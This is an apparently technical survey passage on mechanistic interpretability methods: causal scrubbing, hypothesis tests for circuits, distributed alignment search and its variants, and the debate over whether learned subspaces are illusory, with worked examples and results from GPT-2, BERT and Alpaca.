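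Redwood Research prefers this kind of replacement, known as resampling ablation, to using zeros or averages because it preserves the usual spread of a component's values while breaking their connection to the current input. It can also show that a component matters even when it has a backup. Suppose a network has learned to use module 3 whenever module 2 outputs zero. Setting module 2's output to zero then hardly affects performance, so module 2 looks unimportant. Replacing that output with a value from another input doesn't trigger the backup, so the network makes mistakes.

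The method can also test a feature that is a direction rather than a whole component. The researcher rewrites the activation as the sum of its projection onto the direction and a remainder, and claims that only the projection matters. The algorithm then resamples the remainder from random inputs.

### The share of loss recovered

The score is usually based on loss, a measure of how wrong the network's predictions are. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the same work, compare the scrubbed network with two reference points:

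share of loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) ÷ (L_shuffled − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the intact network, and L_shuffled is its loss with the correct answers shuffled among the inputs. A score of 100 per cent means scrubbing left the average loss unchanged. A score of 0 means the scrubbed network does no better than one whose outputs are unrelated to its inputs. The score can also be negative or exceed 100 per cent.

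In the three-number network, z is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the loss is the squared error (y − z)². The intact network's loss is 0. With shuffled answers, it is off by 2 half the time, for a loss of 4, so its average loss is 2.

| Explanation | Coordinates from an input with the same z | Runs with the right output | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| z acts through c | c | 100% | 100% |
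| z acts through a | a | 50% | 0% |
| z acts through c and a together | c, a | 100% | 100% |
| nothing matters | none | 50% | 0% |

Causal scrubbing rejects the explanation that includes only a, because c then comes from a random input and the output is correct only by chance. But it gives a perfect score to the explanation that includes both a and c, even though nothing in the network reads a.

No dataset could change this, because the algorithm only makes swaps that would be harmless if the explanation were true, and naming an extra component leaves fewer swaps to make. At the extreme, a researcher could claim that every component matters and depends on the entire input. The algorithm would then have nothing to replace, and she would score 100 per cent without having explained anything. To find out whether a is necessary, she also has to test the smaller explanation, "z acts through c".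 That explanation scores 100 per cent too, so she can drop a.

### Balanced parentheses

Redwood's first test case was a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced, like (()()), or unbalanced, like )(. It has three layers with two attention heads each. From earlier work, the researchers believed that heads 1.0 and 2.0 (the first number is the layer, counting from zero) check whether the string has as many opening as closing parentheses and begins with an opening one. They believed that head 2.1 checks whether opening parentheses ever outnumber closing ones when the string is read from right to left.

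| Explanation | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 only compare the counts; 2.1 makes the second check | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check the first parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, plus how 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| The same, plus how 2.1 gets its information instead | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
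| Both additions together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

More detailed explanations permit more swaps, so their scores tend to fall. The full explanation uses up to 51 different inputs in a single run. Its loss of 1.22 is almost exactly the sum of the losses from the two partial explanations above it, which suggests that their errors add together.

In one of the detailed explanations, the researchers proposed that head 0.0 writes the proportion of opening parentheses along a single direction. When they resampled everything else in that head's output at the relevant position, the score stayed at 88 per cent, which supports this claim.

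The first explanation in the table was wrong about heads 1.0 and 2.0, yet it scored 88 per cent. Strings that pass the count usually also begin correctly, so swapping between them lowers the score only slightly. The researchers noted that they could not have known from the score alone that something was missing. They saw the problem only after trying a better explanation. If two properties always occur together in the dataset, causal scrubbing can't distinguish them.

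The percentages also make the explanations look better than they are. About 26 per cent of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored its input and always gave a 26 per cent chance of balance would have a loss of 0.57. It would "recover" 87 per cent of the loss on the same scale, well above the 72 per cent for the full explanation. One reason is that the 0 per cent mark is a very confident network with shuffled answers, and its confident mistakes add heavily to the loss. The scrubbed network is also still confident when it is wrong, so it has twice the loss of the constant guess even though it is more accurate (82 against 74 per cent). Redwood's researchers later acknowledged that they should have reported this comparison, though they expected the scrubbed network to beat a constant guess if its confidence were recalibrated.

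### Induction in a small language model

Induction is a language model's tendency to continue a repeated sequence. If "Dursley" appeared earlier in a text and "Durs" has just appeared again, an induction head attends to what followed "Durs" last time and predicts "ley". In the standard account, a head in the previous layer marks each token with the one before it, which lets the induction head find the right place.

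*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account in a two-layer model with attention heads but no MLPs. An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions to determine which positions to copy values from. In the standard account, queries and values depend only on the token at their own position, and keys depend only on the previous-token head.

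The model's loss on suitable text was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the researchers replaced the two induction heads' outputs with those from an unrelated text. A loss of 0.160 scores 100 per cent here and a loss of 0.213 scores 0 per cent, so these scores aren't comparable with those for parentheses.

| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
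| Adds the average attention of all first-layer heads to the current or previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads untouched for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treats three of those heads as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Adds a rule for when the previous-token head behaves unusually | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

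The first row shows why it helps to test all parts of the standard account together. Each part keeps at least half of the heads' contribution when tested separately, but together they keep about a third. The refinements show what the account leaves out. For example, the induction heads match several tokens rather than one, so they respond more strongly if "Durs" follows the same token as before.

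The best explanation scored lower than a less detailed one. The version that scored 91 per cent leaves four heads alone without describing what they do. The researchers preferred a more specific account of three of them, even though it lowered the score to 86 per cent. They then recovered some of the difference by listing cases, such as words after "a" or "an", where the previous-token head attends elsewhere. They had no formula for weighing detail against score.

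### The indirect-object circuit

Alexandre Variengien, a co-author of the original paper on this circuit in GPT-2 small, later tested the circuit with causal scrubbing. In the paper, the model kept 87 per cent of its logit difference when the team replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations. Under causal scrubbing, it kept 50 per cent when he left paths through the MLPs unrestricted and 22 per cent when he restricted them too. Results varied widely between prompts, but these last two figures are averages over 100 prompts, accurate to within roughly 6 percentage points.

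Variengien thinks part of the gap arises because substituting values from other sentences does more damage than substituting averages. The original test also let a head in the circuit receive correct information from another head along a path the paper never mentioned. Causal scrubbing replaces that information unless the path is part of the explanation. He concluded that the explanation was less complete than he had thought, but he didn't abandon it. The circuit may still be one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, even though many others contribute.

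### How a false explanation can score well

Leaving something out of an explanation normally lowers the score, but can also raise it. For example, GPT-2 small's negative name movers make the right answer less likely. If a researcher omits them from the explanation, resampling weakens their effect and improves performance, which can hide the damage from another omission.

Errors can also cancel. Suppose a network's output contains two error terms that are always equal, both +0.5 or both −0.5. The squared total error is always 1. If the researcher's explanation treats the terms as unrelated, the algorithm draws them separately. They then have opposite signs half the time and cancel, so the average squared error falls to 0.5. Something similar happened with the parentheses when the input to head 2.1 was split into several parts and each was drawn from a different string. The score rose from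 77 to 84 per cent, an increase the researchers considered unjustified.

They also constructed a more extreme case, in which a network has to guess one bit of a scrambled number or answer "don't know". On easy questions, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. On hard questions, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. A network that can't unscramble numbers should guess on easy questions and decline hard ones. If the two kinds are equally common, it averages 0.25 points per question.

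Now suppose someone claims that the network computes the right answer to every hard question. For a hard question whose answer is 1, the algorithm may substitute an easy question on which the network happened to output 1. This turns half of the "don't know" responses into correct answers worth 10 points each. The scrubbed network averages about 2.6 points, ten times the real network's score, even though the explanation is false.

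Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary add details to an explanation to change its score as much as possible. Here the adversary would require that hard questions be replaced only with hard questions, and the score would drop back to 0.25. But the researchers haven't worked out what to do when the adversary's description of the network's computation can't be combined with the original one.

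### The dataset, the metric and the cost

Causal scrubbing can only make swaps between inputs in the dataset. If an explanation depends on particular names appearing at several exact positions in a text, the dataset may not contain a second text that matches. Researchers could generate matching inputs instead of searching for them. Continuous variables cause a similar problem, because the algorithm accepts only inputs with exactly the same value. Redwood Research experimented with a version that also allows approximate matches, but hadn't settled how to combine two such explanations.

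The average loss can also stay the same while individual outputs change. For example, a network that is right on 80 per cent of inputs can have the same average loss as a scrubbed version that is right on a different 80 per cent. Chan and colleagues chose the average because matching every output would require explaining any noise in the network's behaviour, and even explaining an untrained network that does nothing interesting. They add that matching every output wouldn't prove the claims about the network's internals either. These are fair reasons, but someone who wants to know why a network gave one particular answer still needs to compare individual outputs.

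Computation can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation, because the algorithm visits a component once for every path from it to the output. For example, ten layers with two relevant components each, where every component connects to both components in the next layer, contain 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths.

### Comparison with causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing resembles the interchange interventions that Geiger and colleagues use in their theory of causal abstraction. The discussion under Redwood Research's post covers two important differences between the methods, and it led to a longer comparison by Jenner and colleagues in 2023.

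Causal scrubbing uses the simpler model only to decide which inputs are interchangeable, and never compares its output with the network's. Suppose someone claims that the three-number network carries −z in c and outputs −z. Two inputs agree on −z exactly when they agree on z, so causal scrubbing makes the same swaps as before and the claim scores 100 per cent. With interchange interventions, the claim's accuracy is 0, because the simpler model predicts the wrong output on every swap.

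Causal scrubbing also differs in treating each path separately. If a component feeds two later ones, causal scrubbing can give them values from different inputs, whereas an interchange intervention gives both the same value. The two methods therefore disagree about some explanations, though it was unclear in that discussion how often this matters in practice.

### What became of the method

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of Redwood Research's post on causal scrubbing, later wrote that the method had convinced the team to stop trying to produce faithful explanations of networks. He thinks few others adopted it because it is a nuisance to implement and makes explanations look bad, which he believes they deserve. Another comment under the post points to more favourable results on very small networks, where an explanation of how a model performs modular addition held up well.

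The authors also came to doubt that they could interpret the scores. A few months after publication, one of them wrote that he didn't know whether a score of 50 per cent meant that an explanation was mostly right or basically wrong. He suggested judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as building inputs that fool the network, which would at least give a low score a practical meaning.

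Resampling has lasted better than the full algorithm. Causal scrubbing inspired the automated circuit search described in the previous section, and MIB's circuit scores also rely on resampling. These methods test which connections matter without requiring the researcher to say what information each one carries.

### Statistical tests of circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single score with separate tests for three properties of an ideal circuit.

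- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other on a random input. In the published tests, the circuit could win between 40 and 60 per cent of the time.
- **Independence:** after removing the circuit, how well the rest of the model does on an input should be statistically unrelated to how well the full model does on it.
- **Minimality:** every edge in the circuit should matter more than an edge added at random.

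The minimality test checks whether a proposed circuit includes unnecessary edges. The researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its new edges and measure how much the output changes. They repeat this many times to estimate the effect of removing a useless edge, then compare it with the effect of removing each of the circuit's own edges. In the three-number network, suppose the proposed circuit contains c and a. Removing c changes the output. Removing a has no effect, and neither does adding d and then removing it, so the test identifies a as unnecessary.

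Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. The two that programmers had built into a network by hand behaved as an ideal circuit should, but the four that researchers had found in trained transformers did less well. The induction circuit passed two of the three tests, and a circuit that completes code documentation passed the minimality test. Removing 20 per cent of the edges from two of the circuits had little effect on how closely they matched the model.

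They also offer easier tests that compare a circuit with random ones. One tests whether the circuit imitates the model better than 90 per cent of random circuits of the same size. The discovered circuits were far from random by this standard, but beating random circuits is easy when most random sets of edges can't do the task at all.

In the three strict tests, the circuit counts as ideal until the data show otherwise, so it can pass either because it is good or because the researchers used too few examples to detect its faults. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that does much better than the model on half the inputs and much worse on the rest would pass.

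## Distributed alignment search: learning the subspace that carries a variable

Patching and causal scrubbing both require the researcher to choose which part of the network to swap. Researchers usually choose a component or a single coordinate because those are easy to list, but a variable may lie along a direction that crosses hundreds of coordinates, which such a list would leave out. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the direction by training. It rotates the hidden vector before the swap and adjusts the rotation until the swap changes the output as a high-level causal model predicts.

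### Why swapping whole coordinates fails

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced DAS with a tiny network that decides whether two bits, p and q, are both 1. Its hidden vector is the input rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Only the input (1, 1) exceeds this threshold, with a sum of 1.88, so the network's output is always correct.

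A researcher might guess that h₁ carries p and h₂ carries q. To test this, she takes (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and replaces the base's h₁ with the source's. If her guess is right, the network now has p = 1 from the source and q = 1 from the base, so it should answer "true". But h₁ becomes 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94, and their sum of 1.54 gives "false". The swap failed because h₂ also depends on p, and it still reflects the base's value of p = 0.

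Rotating the hidden vector back by 20 degrees fixes this, because the first coordinate then equals p and the second equals q. If she swaps the first coordinate and undoes the rotation, the hidden vector is (0.60, 1.28) and the answer is "true".

This is the only one of the 16 possible pairs of base and source on which swapping h₁ gives the wrong answer, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of h₁ is 15/16, or 94 per cent. But a network that always answered "false" would score 75 per cent, because that is the predicted answer for 12 of the 16 pairs.

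### The procedure

1. Write down a high-level causal model of the task and choose the variable to locate.
2. Choose a layer and a token position. The hidden vector there, h, has d coordinates.
3. Run the network on a base input and a source input to get h_b and h_s.
4. Multiply both vectors by an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates them without changing their lengths or the angle between them.
5. Replace the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source, then rotate back.
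6. Run the rest of the network from the altered vector.
7. Adjust Q by gradient descent to make the causal model's predicted output more likely, and repeat with other pairs. The network's own weights stay fixed.

Steps 4 and 5 are called a distributed interchange intervention. As a formula,

h_new = h_b + QᵀP_kQ(h_s − h_b)

where P_k keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero. If k is 1, only the first row of Q matters. Calling that row q, the formula becomes h_new = h_b + (q·h_s − q·h_b)q, so the swap changes the base's value along q and nothing else.

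Let y* be the output of the causal model on the base input when the chosen variable has its source value. The training loss, summed over pairs of inputs, is

L(Q) = −Σ log p(y* | base input, with h set to h_new)

Training uses this loss rather than the IIA. The IIA is the share of pairs for which the network outputs y*, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't optimize it. If the causal model has several variables, each gets its own block of rotated coordinates and can take its value from a different source input.

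Only the first k rows of the matrix Q affect the swap. Geiger and colleagues note that for two directions in a vector of 512 numbers, about 512 × 2 parameters would be enough, instead of the 512 × 512 in the full matrix.

### Carrying the one

The MIB benchmark illustrates the test with two-digit addition. The hypothesis is that a language model adds the ones digits, stores whether to carry a one, and uses that information when it adds the tens digits.

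Suppose the base is "17+25=" and the source is "30+47=". In the base, 7 + 5 = 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In the source, 0 + 7 = 7, so the carry is 0. If the base's carry is changed to 0 in the causal model, the ones digit is still 2, but the tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the output is 32. The researcher then replaces the base's values in the language model's proposed subspace with the source's, and the intervention succeeds if the language model also outputs 32. The language model is unlikely to do this by accident, since the answers to the two original sums are 42 and 77.

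When Mueller and colleagues ran the experiment, DAS performed poorly, reaching an IIA of 35 per cent, which they consider chance, at the best layer of Gemma-2 2B and 65 per cent at the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B. They suspect the models differ because Llama's tokenizer encodes a multi-digit number as one token, while Gemma's encodes each digit separately. Perhaps neither model has a carry variable, or perhaps they represent it non-linearly, in which case no rotation would isolate it.

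### The first experiments

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on the task of comparing two pairs of objects, this time with a small three-layer network that they trained rather than built by hand. They compared three causal models, all of which solve the task perfectly. These are the IIA scores in the first layer, which had 16 neurons:

| Variables in the causal model | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 8 | Best alignment with whole neurons |
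|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 88% | 97% | 100% | 73% |
| Whether the first pair matches | 85% | 85% | 90% | 64% |
| Which object comes first | 51% | 50% | 52% | 50% |

Here k is the number of dimensions per variable. The perfect score used eight dimensions for each of two variables, which together make up the entire layer, but one dimension each still gave 88 per cent. In the second layer, the same causal model scored at most 57 per cent with 16 neurons, presumably because the network had already begun to combine the two comparisons into its answer.

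A layer of 32 neurons contains about 600 million different groups of 16. Geiger and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search through all of them would take about 600 million seconds, or 19 years, while DAS took 502 seconds.

The second experiment tested BERT, a 12-layer language model, on natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers trained it on pairs of sentences differing in one word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car". Negation reverses the relation between the words, so "The people are not playing sitars" doesn't imply "The people are not playing instruments". The causal model had one variable for negation and another for whether the first word implies the second.

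With 256 of the 768 dimensions for each variable, DAS reached an IIA of 100 per cent at layer 9. The closest alignment with whole neurons scored 51 per cent. The paper also gives brute-force scores for this task, but they match those for the equality task in every column, which looks like a copying error.

Geiger and colleagues then kept the first rotation fixed and trained a second one within the subspace to find a simpler variable. The subspace for "the first word implies the second" contained a smaller one that carried the identity of a word, with an IIA of 98 per cent. They concluded that BERT was storing the two words there rather than the relation between them. The same test on the equality task gave an IIA of 51 per cent, so that network seemed to represent whether the objects matched without storing which objects they were. An IIA of 100 per cent therefore does not show whether the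 subspace holds the variable itself or the information needed to compute it later.

Each of these scores is the best of three training runs, measured on the same pairs that Geiger and colleagues used to train the rotation.

### Learning the size of the subspace

DAS requires the researcher to choose k. For a vector of 1,024 numbers, trying every k would mean training 1,024 rotations at each layer and token position. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns k along with the rotation.

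It replaces the all-or-nothing swap with a mixture. For a single variable, rotated coordinate i becomes

(1 − m_i) · base value + m_i · source value, where m_i ≈ sigmoid((b − i) ÷ β)

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The boundary b is learnable, and β controls how sharp the boundary is. If b = 2.5 and β = 1, the first four coordinates have weights of 0.82, 0.62, 0.38 and 0.18. With β = 0.1, the second has a weight of 0.99 and the third 0.01, so the method swaps the first two coordinates almost completely and barely changes the others. Training lowers β gradually, and the final test rounds every weight to 0 or 1.

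Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion parameters that can follow instructions. They told it to say yes only if an item's price was between two limits, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. Alpaca was right 85 per cent of the time. Four causal models could explain how it did this:

| Variables in the causal model | Best IIA | Random rotation | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
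| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% | 1.1 |
| That, and whether it is below the upper limit | 86% | about 50% | 1.0 |
| The mid-point between the limits | 70% | about 60% | 0.4 |
| The two limits as one interval | 72% | about 60% | 0.5 |

In the last column, scores are rescaled so that a random rotation is 0 and Alpaca's accuracy on the task is 1. IIA can exceed task accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects one of the model's mistakes. The first two explanations score much higher than the others, and the difference is clearer after rescaling. But the explanation with the highest score describes only one of the two comparisons Alpaca has to make. A more detailed explanation can fail in more ways, as with causal scrubbing.

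For the model with both comparisons, IIA reached 83 per cent at one token position in layer 10, compared with 53 per cent for a random rotation. It dropped over the next few tokens and rose again at the last token in later layers. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca makes the comparisons around layer 10 and later copies the results to the position where it answers. Each variable took up 5 to 10 per cent of the hidden vector, or roughly 200 to 400 of its 4,096 dimensions. That is a lot for a yes-or-no variable, so the subspace the method found may contain other information as well.

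The transfer tests are the strongest part of the study. A rotation trained on limits of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars worked equally well for limits of 2.51 and 5.51, with an IIA of 95 per cent. Adding irrelevant text before the instruction, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No", left the IIA for both comparisons at 83 per cent. A subspace that only pushed the output towards the word "Yes" would have failed the "True" and "False" test.

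### Choosing inputs that separate two variables

The score is informative only if different variables predict different outputs for the input pairs. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) gives an example with multiple-choice questions. The base asks what colour coconuts are and offers four colours labelled X, C, P and A. Brown is second, so the answer is "C". The source is another question, with options labelled K, B, Q and D, whose answer is fourth.

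The swap should make the model output "A", the fourth label in the base, if the subspace carries the answer's position, and "D" if it carries the label itself. If both questions used the labels A to D, the expected output would be "D" in either case, so successful swaps could not distinguish the two hypotheses. MIB therefore includes pairs that differ in both the position and the labels.

A pair of inputs can fail to separate two variables. In one example from MIB's addition data, the base is "17+75" and the source is "11+71". Changing the carry from 1 to 0 changes the base's answer from 92 to 82, which is also the answer to the source sum. A subspace that encoded the entire answer would therefore pass this test, as would one that encoded only the carry. MIB uses such pairs because they change little else in the input, and it mixes them equally with random pairs.

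Researchers also need swaps that should have no effect. RAVEL, a set of prompts about the attributes of cities, people and other entities, tests whether a method can change one attribute without changing the rest. If the base prompt is about the language people speak in Paris, changing the continent should not change the answer. In MIB's version, half the prompts are about the attribute that the researcher changes and half are about another one. Swapping the whole hidden vector scores poorly on this mixture because it changes every attribute.

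### Size, location and held-out data

A larger k makes it easier to carry the variable but also brings in more unrelated information. If k equals d, the method swaps the whole vector and the rotation makes no difference, so DAS becomes ordinary activation patching. Several recent studies of grammar instead use a single direction (k = 1). *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), which studies how language models learn sentences such as questions with a displaced object, does this for a variable with only two values. It reports 80 training steps of 25 examples for each combination of layer and position, which takes little enough compute to search many locations. By contrast, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses Boundless DAS to avoid choosing k by hand.

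Each layer and token position needs its own rotation, so searching more locations means training more rotations. Wu and colleagues limited their search to seven of Alpaca's 32 layers. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) covers every layer and every position in its sentence templates.

Searching many locations also inflates the best score, because some locations will do well by luck. MIB therefore trains the rotation on one set of data, tunes the method on another and tests the result on a third. Its private test set for the task about Mary and John contains names that do not appear in the public data. Held-out data are especially important because DAS can find subspaces that appear successful even in untrained networks. *Perturbation* (2026) raises this problem and also notes that DAS cannot find non-linear structure.

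*PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) narrows the search before training any rotation. For a set of input pairs, it records how swapping each variable changes the causal model's output and how swapping each candidate part changes the network's output. It then uses optimal transport to match variables to parts so that the total difference between their effects is as small as possible. Running DAS only at the matched locations was about as accurate as running it everywhere, and roughly 3.6 times as fast on binary addition and 20 times as fast on multiple-choice questions.

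### HyperDAS

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second neural network to choose the token positions and the subspace, though the researcher still chooses the layer. The network's inputs are a description, such as "the country of a city", and the target model's hidden vectors for the base and source prompts. For the base "Vienna is in" and the source "I love Paris", it might pair the last token of "Vienna" with "Paris" and select a subspace for "country". The swap then makes the target model answer "France".

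To produce a different subspace for each concept, HyperDAS starts from a shared set of directions R′ and reflects them:

R = R′(I − 2vvᵀ ÷ vᵀv)

I is the identity matrix, and the second network computes the vector v from the description and the prompts. The reflection keeps the directions at right angles to each other. The main experiments used 128 directions out of 4,096.

Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS on RAVEL with Llama3-8B. The score is the average of the percentage of swaps that change the intended attribute and the percentage that leave other attributes unchanged. They compared HyperDAS with multi-task DAS, which trains on both goals but always swaps the last token of the entity's name.

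| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Multi-task DAS | 76.0 |
| HyperDAS, trained separately for each type of entity | 84.7 |
| HyperDAS, trained on all types together | 80.7 |
| HyperDAS with symmetric token selection, trained separately | 76.9 |
| HyperDAS with symmetric token selection, trained together | 54.8 |

HyperDAS changed the intended attribute in 71 per cent of swaps for cities, up from 56 per cent, but it was no better than multi-task DAS at changing the attribute for Nobel laureates and occupations.

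The symmetric versions of HyperDAS treat the base and source prompts alike when choosing tokens. Sun and colleagues tested them because a concept should have the same location whether one reads it or changes it. Without this restriction, HyperDAS usually took information from the last token of a three-token city name but inserted it at the second-to-last. The restriction removed most of HyperDAS's advantage over multi-task DAS, so the unrestricted version's higher score may reflect a better way to change the output more than a better account of where the model stores the attribute.

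Sun and colleagues knew that a powerful search can exploit the test. For example, the second network could have scored well without finding a subspace for the intended attribute by learning to swap only when the base prompt asked about that attribute. They prevented this by hiding that part of the prompt from the network. They also trained the network to pair each source token with only one base token and enforced this during testing. HyperDAS needed about 2.4 times as much computation as multi-task DAS for one attribute, but less memory when handling all 23 attributes together.

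### What the researcher needs before starting

DAS requires a hypothesis about the task, expressed as a causal model with at least one variable that the researcher can change, so it can't discover a variable that nobody has thought of. It also requires pairs of inputs on which that variable differs, each pair labeled with the output that should follow when the variable's value is swapped. The causal model usually generates these labels, so DAS is difficult to apply to tasks that nobody can describe as an algorithm.

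A low IIA could mean that the hypothesis is wrong, that the search failed, or that the variable is non-linear. Wu and colleagues argue that an IIA of 100 per cent would identify a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one. Scores are usually lower in practice, and Geiger and colleagues recommend using them to rank competing causal models.

Muratore and Mathis point out that IIA uses only the causal model's output, so the researcher doesn't need to specify the rest of the algorithm. In their method, she lists the possible answers for each prompt and states how a swap should change the choice among them. For the multiple-choice question, she lists the four labels and says that the source's position should replace the base's. The method uses the language model's probabilities for the listed answers as the training target, so she doesn't need to know which answers are right.

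On MIB, this approach performed about as well as supervised training with the same amount of data and computation. On science questions, it predicted the language model's own answers, including its mistakes, better than a subspace trained on correct answers. The researcher still has to choose the variable and sometimes also solve the task. To locate the carry in two-digit addition, for example, she must write down the sum with and without the carry for every prompt.

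## When a learned subspace is not the one the network uses

A high IIA means that swapping a subspace changes the output as the causal model predicts, but the network may not use that subspace when nobody intervenes. In the three-number network, for example, several different directions pass the test perfectly.

### Three directions that pass the same test

Suppose a researcher swaps along a single unit direction u = (u_c, u_a, u_d), with z = −1 as the base and z = +1 as the source. The two hidden vectors differ by (2, 2, 0). Measured along u, that difference is 2(u_c + u_a), and the swap adds this multiple of u to the base. Each unit of u changes the output by u_c + 2u_d, because y = c + 2d. Together,

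change in y = 2(u_c + u_a)(u_c + 2u_d)

The first bracket measures how much the two inputs differ along u, and the second how much the output responds to u. To move y from −1 to +1, the change has to be 2, so the brackets must multiply to 1. At least three simple directions manage this:

| Direction u | Hidden vector after the swap | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | +1 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (1, 1, 0) | +1 |
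| (0, 1, 1)/√2 | (−1, 0, 1) | +1 |

The reverse swap works equally well, so each direction has an IIA of 100 per cent. The direction (1, 0, 0) is the coordinate c, which really carries the answer. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 mixes c with its unread copy, a, and swapping along it recreates the source's hidden vector exactly. The direction (0, 1, 1)/√2 doesn't include c. It gets its information from a and its effect from d, which is zero for every input. After the swap, a is 0 and d is 1, a state that no input produces. The coordinate c still holds the base's value of −1, and the output is +1 only because 2d outweighs it.

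Infinitely many other directions satisfy the equation, and training does not necessarily favour the right one. If a larger y makes "+1" more probable, DAS favours a direction of about (0.71, 0.44, 0.55), which mixes all three coordinates and raises y to 3.16.

### Evidence from GPT-2

This example comes from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), who list the coordinates in a different order. They call *a* "causally disconnected" and *d* "dormant", and argue that the MLP layers of real transformers contain many such pairs.

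In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden activations per token, which a matrix maps to 768 numbers that are added to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations, or three-quarters, therefore have no effect on later computation. Information that enters the MLP from the residual stream can usually still be detected in these dimensions. The matrix can also produce any vector in the residual stream, so some direction in the hidden activations will produce whatever signal affects the later components. A direction that combines this information with that signal will pass a swap test even if the MLP contributes nothing to the task.

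Makelov and colleagues looked for such a direction with the sentences about Mary and John. According to the earlier circuit analysis, heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers in later layers use this signal to choose the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups, but the earlier analysis found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find one direction for name position in this MLP's hidden activations, and another in the residual stream after layer 8.

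They measured how much each swap reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. A reduction of 100 per cent means that the two names have equal logits on average, and a larger reduction means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average. They also split each direction into a part that later components read and a part that those components don't read.

| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
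|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| MLP direction | 47% | 4% |
| its read part only | 14% | 0.2% |
| its unread part only | 0% | 0% |
| Whole residual stream | 124% | 55% |
| Residual-stream direction | 141% | 75% |
| its read part only | 128% | 63% |
| its unread part only | 14% | 0.4% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP had a large effect, but swapping the entire activation that contains it slightly strengthened the original answer. Most of the direction's effect also disappeared when its unread part was removed. Later components together read every dimension of the residual stream, so there the researchers counted as "read" only the 192 dimensions that the three main name movers use to decide where to attend. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect without its unread part. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly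 shifts the name movers' attention, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions.

Overfitting doesn't explain the result for the MLP, because the test sentences used new names, objects and places and a template that wasn't in the DAS training data. The choice of a single direction doesn't explain it either, because the same problem appeared with 100 dimensions, where the reduction for the MLP rose to 62 per cent.

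As a control, the researchers trained DAS on an MLP with random weights and added the change caused by the swap to the real MLP's output. The resulting direction reduced the logit difference more than the original one did. They conclude that such a direction exists because of the MLP's position in the network, regardless of what the MLP has learned. They expect to find one in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

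They also tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL. For pairs of facts such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, DAS found directions in the MLPs that changed the answer from "Paris" to "Rome". Again, swapping only the read part or the whole MLP activation had little effect.

This may explain why Hase and colleagues found that researchers can edit a fact in layers where the model doesn't seem to store it. Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME, makes a simple change to the matrix that produces an MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues closely imitated this change in layers 20 to 35 by intervening on one direction. When they removed the unread part of the direction, no intervention raised the new answer's probability by as much as 0.001. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant direction, as raising d did in the three-number network.

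### Whether it is an illusion

Several of the researchers who developed DAS object to the word "illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replicated the experiment in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and got similar figures, with an IIA of 70 per cent in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP. They disagree with Makelov and colleagues about what the figures mean.

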